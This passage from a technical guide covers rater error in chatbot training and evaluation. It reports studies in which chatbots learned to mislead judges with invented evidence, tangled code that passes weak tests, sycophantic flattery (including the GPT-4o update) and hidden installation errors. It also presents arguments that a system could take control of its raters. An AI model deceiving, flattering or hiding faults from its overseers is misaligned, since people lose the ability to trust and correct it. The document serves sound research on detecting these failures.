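Dropping the flagged labels helps even though most of them are correct, but reversing them makes the data worse than before. Dropping them also removes some of the most useful training examples, a loss the table doesn't show, because correct labels that a model gives a low probability are often about unusual or difficult replies.

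A stricter check can also flag correct work as wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programs that passed their original tests but failed a more extensive set. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong.

The 39 percent figure for HH-RLHF probably reflects the method as much as the raters. Pan and colleagues' reward models score each reply separately, but the labels in HH-RLHF record which of two replies won. If a good reply loses to a better one, or a bad reply beats a worse one, the label is correct, but a detector that sees each reply alone would have reason to flag it. The two comparison datasets have by far the most flags, which fits this explanation. Pan and colleagues say only that flagged samples "potentially" contain noisy preferences.

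HH-RLHF combines comparisons about helpfulness and harm. Raters may be right to prefer an answer to an innocent question over a polite refusal in the helpfulness part, and right to prefer a refusal in the harm part. An error detector that ignores where each comparison came from may flag one of these correct labels. In source-aware cleaning, the developer instead trains a separate detector on each part, re-rates a random sample of flagged and unflagged labels from each, and drops flagged labels only where the sample shows that most of them are wrong. The unflagged sample shows how many errors the detector misses.

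Re-rating only the verdicts most likely to be wrong often takes less work than re-rating all of them. Gupta and Joshi report that in one audit of 226,000 answers rejected by rule-based checkers, 38.5 percent were correct. TinyV therefore has a small model recheck each answer the checker rejects. This improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step only 6 percent longer.

With human raters, approvals may need rechecking rather than rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) considers verifiers whose rejections are reliable but whose approvals are not. It treats rejected replies as trustworthy examples of what to avoid and approved replies as unproven. Whether this method suits a group of raters also depends on how often the chatbot is correct. Suppose raters approve 25 percent of wrong replies (e0 = 0.25) and reject 10 percent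 of correct ones (e1 = 0.10). If 60 percent of replies are correct, 83 percent of the rejected replies are wrong. On hard questions, where only 20 percent of replies are correct, 97 percent of the rejected replies are wrong, but so are 53 percent of the approved ones.

### Choosing a remedy

The table assumes that the developer has some hidden check items or specialist ratings. Without them, it is hard to tell which row applies.

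| Kind of error and what the developer knows | Remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, with the same rates everywhere | Usually no correction; collect more ratings and weaken the drift penalty if learning stalls | Unnoticed differences between subjects |
| Independent errors, with known rates that differ by subject | Correct each subject separately | Very noisy rewards where the multiplier is small |
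| Independent errors, where one rating has a large effect | Re-rate the item | The second rater may share the first one's mistake |
| Randomly reversed comparisons, with a roughly known rate | Correct with a flip-aware loss | Exaggerated preferences where informed people disagree |
| Approvals reliable, rejections doubtful | Re-rate a sample of rejections, or all of them if a second opinion is cheap | The second judge may approve wrong replies |
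| Rejections reliable, approvals doubtful | Re-rate approvals, or learn only from rejections | Little guidance about what a good reply looks like |
| A reference answer known to be wrong | Clean the reference set and rescore the replies | The new answer may also be incomplete |
| A question that no available judge can settle | Drop it | The chatbot gets no practice on such questions |
| Labels flagged by a model, not yet checked | Re-rate a sample, then drop flagged labels if most are wrong | Losing rare but correct labels |
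| Raters wrong more often than right on a subject | Drop their ratings and use specialists | Specialists may share the misconception |
| Errors that depend on a known feature of the reply, such as its tone | Re-rate with a better task, or correct with separate rates for each kind of reply | The chatbot may find another feature that misleads raters |

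## When a chatbot learns to look correct

Suppose raters approve 70 percent of a chatbot's cautious correct replies and 75 percent of its confident wrong ones. If those are its only two ways to answer a question, training favours the wrong answer. Adding raters doesn't help, because it only measures the same preference more precisely. With 100 ratings of each reply, the correct one will get more approvals by luck about one time in five, but with 1,000 ratings of each, it will do so less than one time in a hundred.

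This is a predictable error, caused here by the tone of the reply. It changes what the chatbot learns, whereas independent errors mostly slow training down.

### How tone competes with correctness

A confident tone may replace correct answers or merely accompany them, depending on what else the chatbot can do. Take these invented approval rates:

| | Correct replies | Wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
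| Confident | 90% | 75% |
| Cautious | 70% | 40% |

Replies that are confident and correct get the highest reward, so a chatbot that can find the right answer learns to give it confidently. If it can't find the right answer, training can only make it sound more confident. A chatbot that is right half the time, whatever its tone, would get 55 percent approval if it were always cautious and 82.5 percent if it were always confident.

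The change in tone also makes the ratings a poorer guide to correctness. Correct replies get 30 points more approval than wrong ones when both are cautious, but only 15 points more when both are confident. Error rates measured before training would therefore be too optimistic after it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far training shifts a feature like tone. They study the ideal result of training with a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The new probability of each reply is then proportional to

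old probability · e^(β · reward)

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. In the opening example, the two replies differ in reward by only 0.05. If they start out equally likely, the wrong one ends up with a probability of 73 percent at β = 20 and 95 percent at β = 60. A small preference among raters can become a nearly fixed habit.

For small β, the effect on any feature is roughly

change in share = β · p(1 − p) · (average reward with the feature − average reward without it)

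where p is the share of replies that had the feature before training. Suppose half the replies in the table are confident and half are correct, with no connection between the two. The average reward is 0.275 higher for confident replies than for cautious ones, and 0.225 higher for correct replies than for wrong ones. At β = 1, confidence therefore rises by about 7 percentage points and correctness by about 6. The chatbot does become more accurate, but its confidence grows faster.

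The formula also shows that rating noise reduces the reward for correctness but doesn't reward confidence, as long as it affects confident and cautious replies equally often. The factor p(1 − p) means that training has little effect on how often a feature appears if the chatbot almost never or almost always shows it.

Shapira and colleagues show that when β is large, a few replies with extremely high rewards can decide the outcome, even if replies of that kind score worse on average.

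### Crowd workers and assertive replies

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo measured how tone affects real raters, using models that are now old. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, with a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each reply contained a factual error. The researchers also checked a sample of the replies themselves.

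| Hidden instruction | Replies with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive replies had the most errors, yet the crowd workers reported the fewest in them. Going by these figures, the workers missed about 43 percent of the faulty replies in the cautious group, 79 percent in the middle group and 91 percent in the assertive group, even if every error they reported was real.

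The researchers' own figures are rough, because they checked only about 60 replies per style and were not neutral judges. The cautious replies also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. But these problems are unlikely to explain why the two columns move in opposite directions.

A separate group scored the replies for overall quality, and their scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise the scores, or good replies may simply sound more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A reward based on overall quality would therefore do little to offset the advantage of a confident tone.

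### Judging answers before and after training

Hosking and colleagues used instructions to change the tone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary training would make wrong replies more convincing without anyone intending it.

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages roughly 5,000 tokens long. The chatbot, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using one of two reward models. The first predicted people's judgements of such arguments, and the second predicted general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

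The other task was programming. In a pilot study, people checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own. Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, although the full set had 34 tests on average.

They then paid people to judge replies from before and after training, plus a bonus for correct judgments. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per reply and could see the passage. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per reply and could run the code. Nobody knew which version had produced a reply.

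| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, e0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the chatbot was trained on the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than random guessing. The false positive rates cover only problems that the chatbot got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which problems it failed.

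The judges didn't get lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The error rate rose for 71 to 90 percent of the judges, depending on the task, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result.

On the questions, the chatbot invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up statistics, and a judge cited them as the reason for agreeing. After training, the chatbot was also less likely to start an argument defending one answer and end it defending the other.

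The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on running tests. Many of these programs passed every test the students wrote. One of them passed only 26.8 percent of the full test set. The earlier version's program was easier to recognise as wrong, even though it passed 58.3 percent.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the chatbot with rewards based on true correctness. Its accuracy improved, and its wrong replies misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

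### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll wanted to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the ICLR 2026 blog track, they report that neither reward model received the story. Each model scored an argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so it could reward plausibility but could not check the answer.

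The chatbot also saw too little of each story, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. In terms of the invented table above, the chatbot could rarely find the right answer, so it could gain reward only by sounding better.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly. They then repaired the setup with the general reward by showing the whole story to both the chatbot and the reward model, switching to the newer Llama 3.1, and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 percent.

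To separate the effects of these changes, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the restored text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the older model or its prompts must also have contributed to the original decline.

They did not repeat the study with human judges, retrain with the task-specific reward, or retrain on the programming task. They found that the code for the programming task had shortened about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense programs. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

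Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were realistic. They said they had deliberately kept the story from the reward model because people with little time cannot check a long text for every answer. Training software also commonly shortens inputs, they said, and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

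The reply is only partly convincing. Hurried readers do miss things, but the judges in the study had the passage and three minutes, while the reward model didn't have the passage at all. Hiding the passage from the chatbot doesn't imitate any human weakness either. The original paper presented the training as standard practice without mentioning either limit.

The critique doesn't dispute that people approved more of the wrong replies after training. It suggests that the likely cause was training in which the chatbot can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, rather than human feedback in general. Developers who train on questions that neither the chatbot nor the raters can answer may have the same problem even without a bug.

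The repaired run also doesn't show that people would be safe from misleading replies. Its chatbot still got 28 percent of the questions wrong. Nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were, and the false positive rate could rise along with accuracy.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that a chatbot can win approval without being honest. After a chatbot was trained on human feedback, more than 80 percent of its replies received the top rating. In one test, Marketplace, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured also became more common, including paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements.

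### Hiding faults and putting on a show

In the experiments so far, raters could in principle have found the mistakes. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider raters who can't, because they see only part of what an AI system did. Their main result follows from simple bookkeeping. For yes-or-no ratings, it begins with

approval − share correct = false positives − false negatives

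where all four quantities are shares of all replies. In the earlier example with 100 replies, approval was 64 percent, 60 percent were correct, and there were 10 false positives and 6 false negatives, so 64 − 60 = 10 − 6.

Now compare the best possible system with one that training has made as good as possible at winning approval. If these really differ, the second gets more approval but performs worse, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must then be larger too, which means the second system causes more false positives, fewer false negatives, or both.

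For rewards that aren't just 0 or 1, Lang and colleagues replace false positives with how much people overestimate the system's work, and false negatives with how much they underestimate it. In the failure they call deceptive inflation, the system's work looks better than the best system's because people overestimate it more. In the other, overjustification, people underestimate the system's work less than they would the best system's, but the work is worse because the system put effort into showing what it did.

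Their example of the first is an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant succeeds 60 percent of the time. A successful installation is worth 2, a visible failure is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because it is harder to repair. On average, installing openly is worth 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 2 = 0.4, and hiding errors is worth 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 3 = 0.

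If the log shows nothing about the installation, the user can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program. Not trying would be worth 0, so if the user gives a hidden failure probability h, the log looks worth −3h. Hiding errors then looks worth 1.2 − 1.2h on average, which is more than 0.4 whenever h is below two thirds. A user who thinks a hidden failure is 20 percent likely would rate the policy of hiding errors at 0.96, although its true value is 0.

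In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the user is too suspicious of a silent log, training favours a setting that fills the log with details the user doesn't want.

In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, gives household examples of both. A child told to clean the house might sweep the dirt under the couch, or might take a detour through the living room with the broom so that the parents see it while they are trying to watch television. Emmons also explains that deception in this sense doesn't require a plan to deceive, because trial and error is enough to produce it if hiding faults brings approval.

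A chatbot that answers questions could hide a fault by omitting contrary evidence that its search found. It could also try to impress raters by adding pages of working and citations to a short answer. Some of this extra detail may be worth including, as Filan suggests, because developers want to know what a system is doing.

The theorem shows that at least one of the failures must occur, but not how large it will be. It assumes unlimited data, perfect training and raters whose choices follow a simple statistical rule. It does not apply when the system that gets the most approval is the best one.

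If developers know what raters believe when they see a given log, they can try to correct for those beliefs. In four small tests, this led to the best policy three times, while ordinary training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, and in practice nobody knows raters' beliefs that precisely. Even with that knowledge, the ratings sometimes don't contain enough information. For example, a successful installation looks the same with or without the command that hides errors, so developers can't tell from ratings alone how much the user minds the command.

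### Agreement with the user and the GPT-4o update

Chatbots can also win approval by agreeing with users, which researchers call sycophancy when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour it. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion, or had the user challenge a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

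The researchers then had another model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the chatbot agree with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward models had favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. Some match between the preference and the chatbot's behaviour was expected, since reward models both measured the preference and chose the replies. But they had measured the preference on a different model's replies, so it seems to carry over from one chatbot to another.

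Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the same person asks the question and rates the reply, because that person already holds the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but when a chatbot's own users provide the ratings, they are rating replies to their own questions.

OpenAI used such ratings in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI writes that the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on April 28.

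OpenAI said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. An added reward can make the combined reward favour agreement even when it has less weight than the main reward. For example, if the main reward scores a correction 0.2 higher than agreement and user ratings score agreement 0.5 higher, the combined reward favours agreement once user ratings make up more than 29 percent of it.

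The tests before release didn't stop the update. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. A test of whether people are pleased will share the error of a reward that favours pleasing them.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The later account is more detailed, but it is an early assessment. It gives no results from training the model without the added reward, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. It also doesn't report whether factual answers became less accurate. Still, this is the clearest case of predictable errors in user ratings affecting a widely used chatbot. Chandna and colleagues accept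 that training on user feedback has misled people in practice.

### Are biased ratings fatal or merely costly?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, goes much further and claims that a system that learned human ratings perfectly and then maximised them perfectly would kill the people who gave them. He argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best way to predict their ratings is to learn the errors too.

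In the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth why a slightly wrong reward would be fatal, rather than harmful only where it is wrong. Wentworth answers that an approximate reward is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are spectacularly wrong in many situations. A powerful system that pursued high ratings would seek out those situations. For example, it might lock the raters into mechanical suits that make them press the thumbs-up button.

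Tyre objects that training would penalise anything like this, and that a system might learn simple rules, such as not hurting people, long before it understood in detail where its ratings came from. Wentworth replies that a system with an accurate model of its training could tell a simulation from reality. It would learn that attacking simulated raters lowers its rating, but could still conclude that controlling the real ones would raise it.

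Another objection is that neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is still slightly more common than any wrong one. If networks can tolerate that much error, biased ratings might make a chatbot only a little worse.

The proviso limits this argument. Suppose each picture of a 7 has one correct label and twenty random ones, spread evenly over the ten digits. The label "7" then appears three times on average and each other digit twice, so the network can learn the right answer. If two of the random labels are replaced with a mistake that all raters share, such as reading a 7 as a 1, then "1" appears 3.8 times on average and "7" only 2.8 times, so the network learns the mistake. The network can therefore tolerate independent errors, and shared errors too rare to outnumber the correct answer, but not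 errors that make a wrong answer the most common one.

A chatbot in training also produces the replies that people rate, whereas a digit recogniser doesn't choose which pictures it sees. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's replies have a flaw that wins them the highest possible rating. If an algorithm picks the highest-rated of 100 replies, it will pick a flawed one 63 percent of the time. Training searches for high ratings in a similar way, so even rare rating errors can matter.

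This does not show that biased ratings are fatal. Most training penalises drift from the starting point, and evidence suggests that the penalty helps. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to write summaries. As they weakened the penalty, people rated the summaries better at first and then worse, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Reinforcement also strengthens only behaviour that the chatbot produces in training, which is different from planning how to get the most reward by any means. Wentworth acknowledges that Yudkowsky's claim applies only if a system optimises hard for ratings, and that training might not produce such a system.

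The experiments so far support the milder view. Chatbots learned to flatter, to argue well for wrong answers and to write code that passed weak tests, but none of them tried to control its raters. This is somewhat reassuring about this kind of training, but much less so about systems that could influence their raters in other ways.

### Warning signs during training

The clearest sign that a chatbot is learning to look correct is that approval rises while accuracy stays flat. To detect this, a developer has to measure accuracy with something other than the ratings used for training, such as hidden check items or careful specialist verdicts. The check items should include the chatbot's own recent mistakes, because a test with only older mistakes would have missed the rise in false positives that Wen and colleagues found.

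A developer can detect some problems before training starts by writing each reply in two versions that differ only in tone, or in whether they agree with the user, and comparing the versions' average rewards. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, the difference predicts which way the chatbot's behavior will shift at first. Using human raters is expensive when the difference is small, because reliably detecting a difference between 70 and 75 percent would take about 1,250 ratings of each version. A reward model can score thousands of pairs cheaply, though it may miss biases that its training data didn't reveal.

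The average difference in reward is a better guide here than the share of comparisons that each version wins. Suppose raters compare an agreeing reply with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing reply to each of nine mediocre corrections 60 percent of the time, but they prefer the tenth correction, which is excellent, to the agreeing reply 99 percent of the time. The agreeing reply wins 54 percent of comparisons overall. But an ordinary reward model trained on these comparisons would give the corrections a slightly higher average score, because it gives so much weight to the one lopsided result.

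A developer can also track features that should change little as accuracy improves, such as length, confident wording, the number of citations or the complexity of code. A sudden loss of variety is another bad sign. When Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original experiment, about 98 percent of the chatbot's answers were "A" in some runs and "B" in others, which made them suspicious enough to read the code. Even before reinforcement learning, the original chatbot had answered "B" 88.5 percent of the time.

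Their discovery suggests a quick check. Before training, someone can try to answer the questions in a few dozen examples using only the exact text that the chatbot and the reward model will receive. If a careful person can't answer them, training will mostly reward replies that sound right.

Automatic lie detectors are not yet a substitute. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly identified faulty code written by a model deliberately trained to sabotage it. But their probe did little better than guessing on the chatbot that had learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

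## Testing whether the chatbot became more correct

If people approve of a chatbot's replies more after training than before, that doesn't show the chatbot became more correct. If their ratings supplied the reward, their approval will almost certainly rise, because training made the replies they approve of more probable. New raters from the same pool would share many of their misconceptions, so approval can rise while accuracy barely changes, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

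### Correcting approval for rater error

A developer who knows the raters' error rates can work back from approval to accuracy. If a is the measured share of "correct" ratings, then

true accuracy = (a − e0) / (1 − e0 − e1)

This is the earlier formula for approval, solved for the share of correct replies. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI judges.

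Suppose raters approve 40 percent of incorrect replies (e0 = 0.4) and reject 10 percent of correct ones (e1 = 0.1). If they approve 70 percent of all replies, the true accuracy is (0.70 − 0.40)/0.50, or 60 percent. If training raises accuracy to 70 percent and the error rates stay the same, approval rises only to 75 percent, so a 10-point gain in accuracy appears as a 5-point gain in approval.

The approval rate can also be lower than the chatbot's accuracy. Lee and colleagues show that it overstates accuracy when accuracy is below e0/(e0 + e1), which is 80 percent here, and understates it when accuracy is above that. These raters would approve only 85 percent of the answers from a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time.

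### Measuring the error rates again

Now suppose that accuracy stays at 60 percent but training makes wrong replies more convincing, so that e0 rises from 0.4 to 0.65. That is about as large a change as Wen and colleagues measured on one task. Approval rises to

0.6 · 0.9 + 0.4 · 0.65 = 0.80

With the old error rates, the formula gives (0.80 − 0.40)/0.50, or 80 percent, a false gain of 20 points. The uncorrected approval rate would have given a false gain of 10 points, so the correction doubled the mistake. With the new rates, the formula gives (0.80 − 0.65)/0.25, or 60 percent again.

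In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found errors of this kind in real data. Two AI judges graded answers to biology questions from two chatbots, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. Correcting both chatbots' scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other. Both 95 percent intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result would have looked statistically significant. The judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when grading Gemma 3. For one judge, the multiplier 1 − e0 − e1 was 0.09 for Gemma 3 and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5.

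A shared correction can give a misleading comparison even when the error rates look similar. On mathematics questions, the two chatbots differed by only 0.3 points, and neither judge's multiplier differed significantly between them. The shared correction still produced differences of 6 and 9 points, again with intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler compared two separate chatbots using AI judges, but comparing a chatbot before and after training raises the same problem. The developer has to measure e0 and e1 again on the trained chatbot's replies and use each version's rates only for that version.

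### How many replies to test

A test should have enough replies to detect a real improvement. The usual standard is 80 percent power at 5 percent significance: a real improvement of the expected size would produce a significant result four times out of five, and a chatbot that hadn't changed would do so only one time in twenty. If approval is a₁ before training and a₂ after, the number of replies needed from each version, with one rating per reply, is about

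n = 7.85 · [a₁(1 − a₁) + a₂(1 − a₂)] / (a₂ − a₁)²

Detecting a rise in approval from 70 to 75 percent takes about 1,250 replies per version. If the raters made no errors, approval would rise from 60 to 70 percent, and about 350 replies per version would be enough.

The figure of 1,250 assumes that the developer knows the error rates exactly. In practice they are estimates, and Lee and colleagues include their uncertainty in the variance of the corrected accuracy c:

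variance = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − c)² · e0(1 − e0)/m₀ + c² · e1(1 − e1)/m₁] / (1 − e0 − e1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct check replies. Suppose the developer has 1,250 ratings for each version, plus 200 wrong and 200 correct check replies. The estimated gain of 10 points then has a 95 percent interval of about ±12 points, so the true gain could be zero.

Someone has to establish the true labels of those 400 check replies, and the same work could measure the gain directly. If specialists judge 400 randomly chosen replies from each version and make no mistakes, the interval for the gain is ±6.6 points, without any ordinary ratings. When the error rates have to be measured afresh for each version, comparing the specialists' verdicts directly is usually better than correcting ordinary ratings.

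Cheap ratings can still sharpen the specialists' estimate. In a method called PPI++, which did best overall in Fiedler's comparison,

accuracy = specialists' share correct + λ · (approval of all replies − approval of the replies specialists judged)

The weight λ is larger when raters are better at telling correct replies from wrong ones. Suppose specialists find that 60 percent of the replies in their sample are correct, and ordinary raters approve 72 percent of that sample but only 70 percent of a much larger set. The sample was probably a little better than average, so the estimate should be lowered. With the best weight for these raters, about 0.57, it falls to 58.9 percent. Even with unlimited ordinary ratings, the developer would still need about 250 specialist verdicts per version, compared with 350 without them.

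### Paired and blinded comparisons

Giving both versions of the chatbot the same questions is more efficient, because differences in question difficulty then affect both versions equally. Suppose training turns 15 percent of the answers from wrong to right and 5 percent from right to wrong, so accuracy rises by 10 points. Error-free raters could detect this with about 155 questions, compared with 350 per version if each version got different questions.

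Pairing helps less when raters make many mistakes. With the raters above, it reduces the number of replies needed per version only from about 1,250 to 1,050, because most differences between paired ratings are rating errors. Having the same person rate both replies, as Kandasamy and colleagues did, also cancels out differences in strictness between raters.

Raters should not know which version wrote a reply, since they may expect the trained one to be better. The developer can remove labels, shuffle the order and give both versions' replies the same formatting. Incidental information can affect even an AI judge's scores. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied a system that answers questions about Korean policy reports. They had an AI judge grade the same 100 answers twice, once with the record of an automatic fact-checking step and once without it. Five answers scored higher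 with the record, and the other 95 scored the same.

Blinding can't hide the style of the reply itself, so a more confident tone may still sway the raters.

Because both versions answer the same questions, the developer should first average the difference between versions within each question, so that repeated ratings of a reply don't count as separate evidence. A bootstrap can then give a confidence interval for the average difference. A program draws questions at random, with replacement, thousands of times, and records how much the average varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resampled whole papers in its analysis of 65,704 pairs of review comments on 82 scientific papers, because comments on the same paper are related.

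The developer should also repeat the analysis with each rater left out in turn. If the result depends on one rater, asking the same raters more questions won't make it much more reliable.

### One reviewer and the Korean policy reports

Khoeurn and colleagues compared two systems that answer questions about 245 regional reports. MARO uses five AI agents, while the simpler system searches the reports once and answers from what it finds. The study shows how much can depend on a few decisions about the analysis, although it did not compare a chatbot before and after training. Both systems were asked 100 questions, 10 of which had no answer in the reports. Six reviewers scored the answers for correctness from 0 to 2, without knowing which system had written which. Five reviewers scored the answers to 28 questions each, and the sixth scored all 100.

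The sixth reviewer chose "cannot assess" for correctness on eight of the ten unanswerable questions and had also misread a separate item about refusals. The researchers clarified the instructions and asked the reviewer to rate all ten questions again. Three of the new scores contradicted the reviewer's own judgment that the answers had failed to refuse properly, so the researchers also calculated the result with those three scores set to 0.

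| Sixth reviewer's ratings of the unanswerable questions | MARO's lead in correctness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings, without the eight "cannot assess" | 0.142 | 0.004 to 0.283 |
| New ratings | 0.117 | −0.023 to 0.258 |
| New ratings, three scores set to 0 | 0.092 | −0.050 to 0.238 |

Only the first interval excludes zero, so someone who stopped there could have claimed a significant improvement in correctness. But the three estimates are close together, and all are compatible with a moderate lead or almost none. The sixth reviewer had so much influence because most questions had only one other reviewer. The result also depended on the other reviewers. Two of them favoured the simpler system, and leaving out either one made MARO's lead significant.

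The result depended on whether the test included the ten unanswerable questions, because the systems handled them differently. The simpler system declined all ten, while MARO usually said that the figure was missing and then gave a related one. An AI judge graded three runs of each system. MARO led by 0.141 on the 90 answerable questions, with an interval above zero, but by only 0.060 on all 100, with an interval that included zero. Either set of questions is defensible, but a developer who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that supports the conclusion they prefer.

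Running each system only once would also have been misleading. Across all 100 questions, the AI judge put MARO ahead in correctness by 0.15 in the first run, by nothing in the second and by 0.03 in the third. MARO's lead in completeness was much more stable. It was 0.367 in the human reviewers' ratings and clearly above zero in every version of the AI-graded analysis. If the test had measured only which answers were better overall, readers could easily have mistaken fuller answers for more correct ones.

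### Fresh questions and audited answers

The final test should use questions that the chatbot hasn't seen in training, even reworded, and that nobody has used to choose between versions. Specialists should judge the replies, with plenty of time and access to sources. If they use reference answers, someone has to check those for errors first.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) built *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned reference set, by keeping 1,000 of the 4,326 short factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and balanced the topics. Where sources disagreed, they corrected the stored answer or dropped the question. They also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. For example, the stored number of UN volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, and the set accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

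These repairs raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score even though the model had not changed. It rose from 54.0 to 56.5 when the researchers dealt with conflicting sources, and to 58.4 when they added the ranges. A developer who cleaned the reference set after testing the old chatbot but before testing the new one could mistake a similar rise for an improvement in the chatbot. Both chatbots need to be scored against the same version of the reference answers.

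Haas and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-4o and two other models had answered wrongly, to keep the test hard. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower than on the original set. Choosing questions this way would ruin a comparison of a chatbot before and after training. If a chatbot has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly, and the developer keeps only the questions it got wrong, its score on those questions will rise from zero to about half when it answers them again, even without any training.

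Scores on SimpleQA Verified without web search have risen quickly. Haas and colleagues measured 55.3 percent accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025. Google DeepMind reported 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro in December 2025. An April 2026 table on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 77.3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Models with web search were already nearly perfect in 2025, so the test mainly measures what a model remembers.

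Newer scores may not be comparable with these, because in August 2026 the research group Epoch AI began telling models to give their best guess and retired its older scores. Models had differed greatly in how often they declined to answer. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2 percent. With the new instruction, the average rate fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. The change makes sense for measuring knowledge, but it would hide whether training had taught a chatbot to admit ignorance.

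In the 2025 results, this choice changes which model scores higher. GPT-4o answered 34.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 19.2 percent for Claude Opus 4. But Claude Opus 4 declined to answer most of the questions, so it was wrong on only about 16 percent of them, while GPT-4o was wrong on about 63 percent. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Claude Opus 4 would score about +0.03 and GPT-4o about −0.28.

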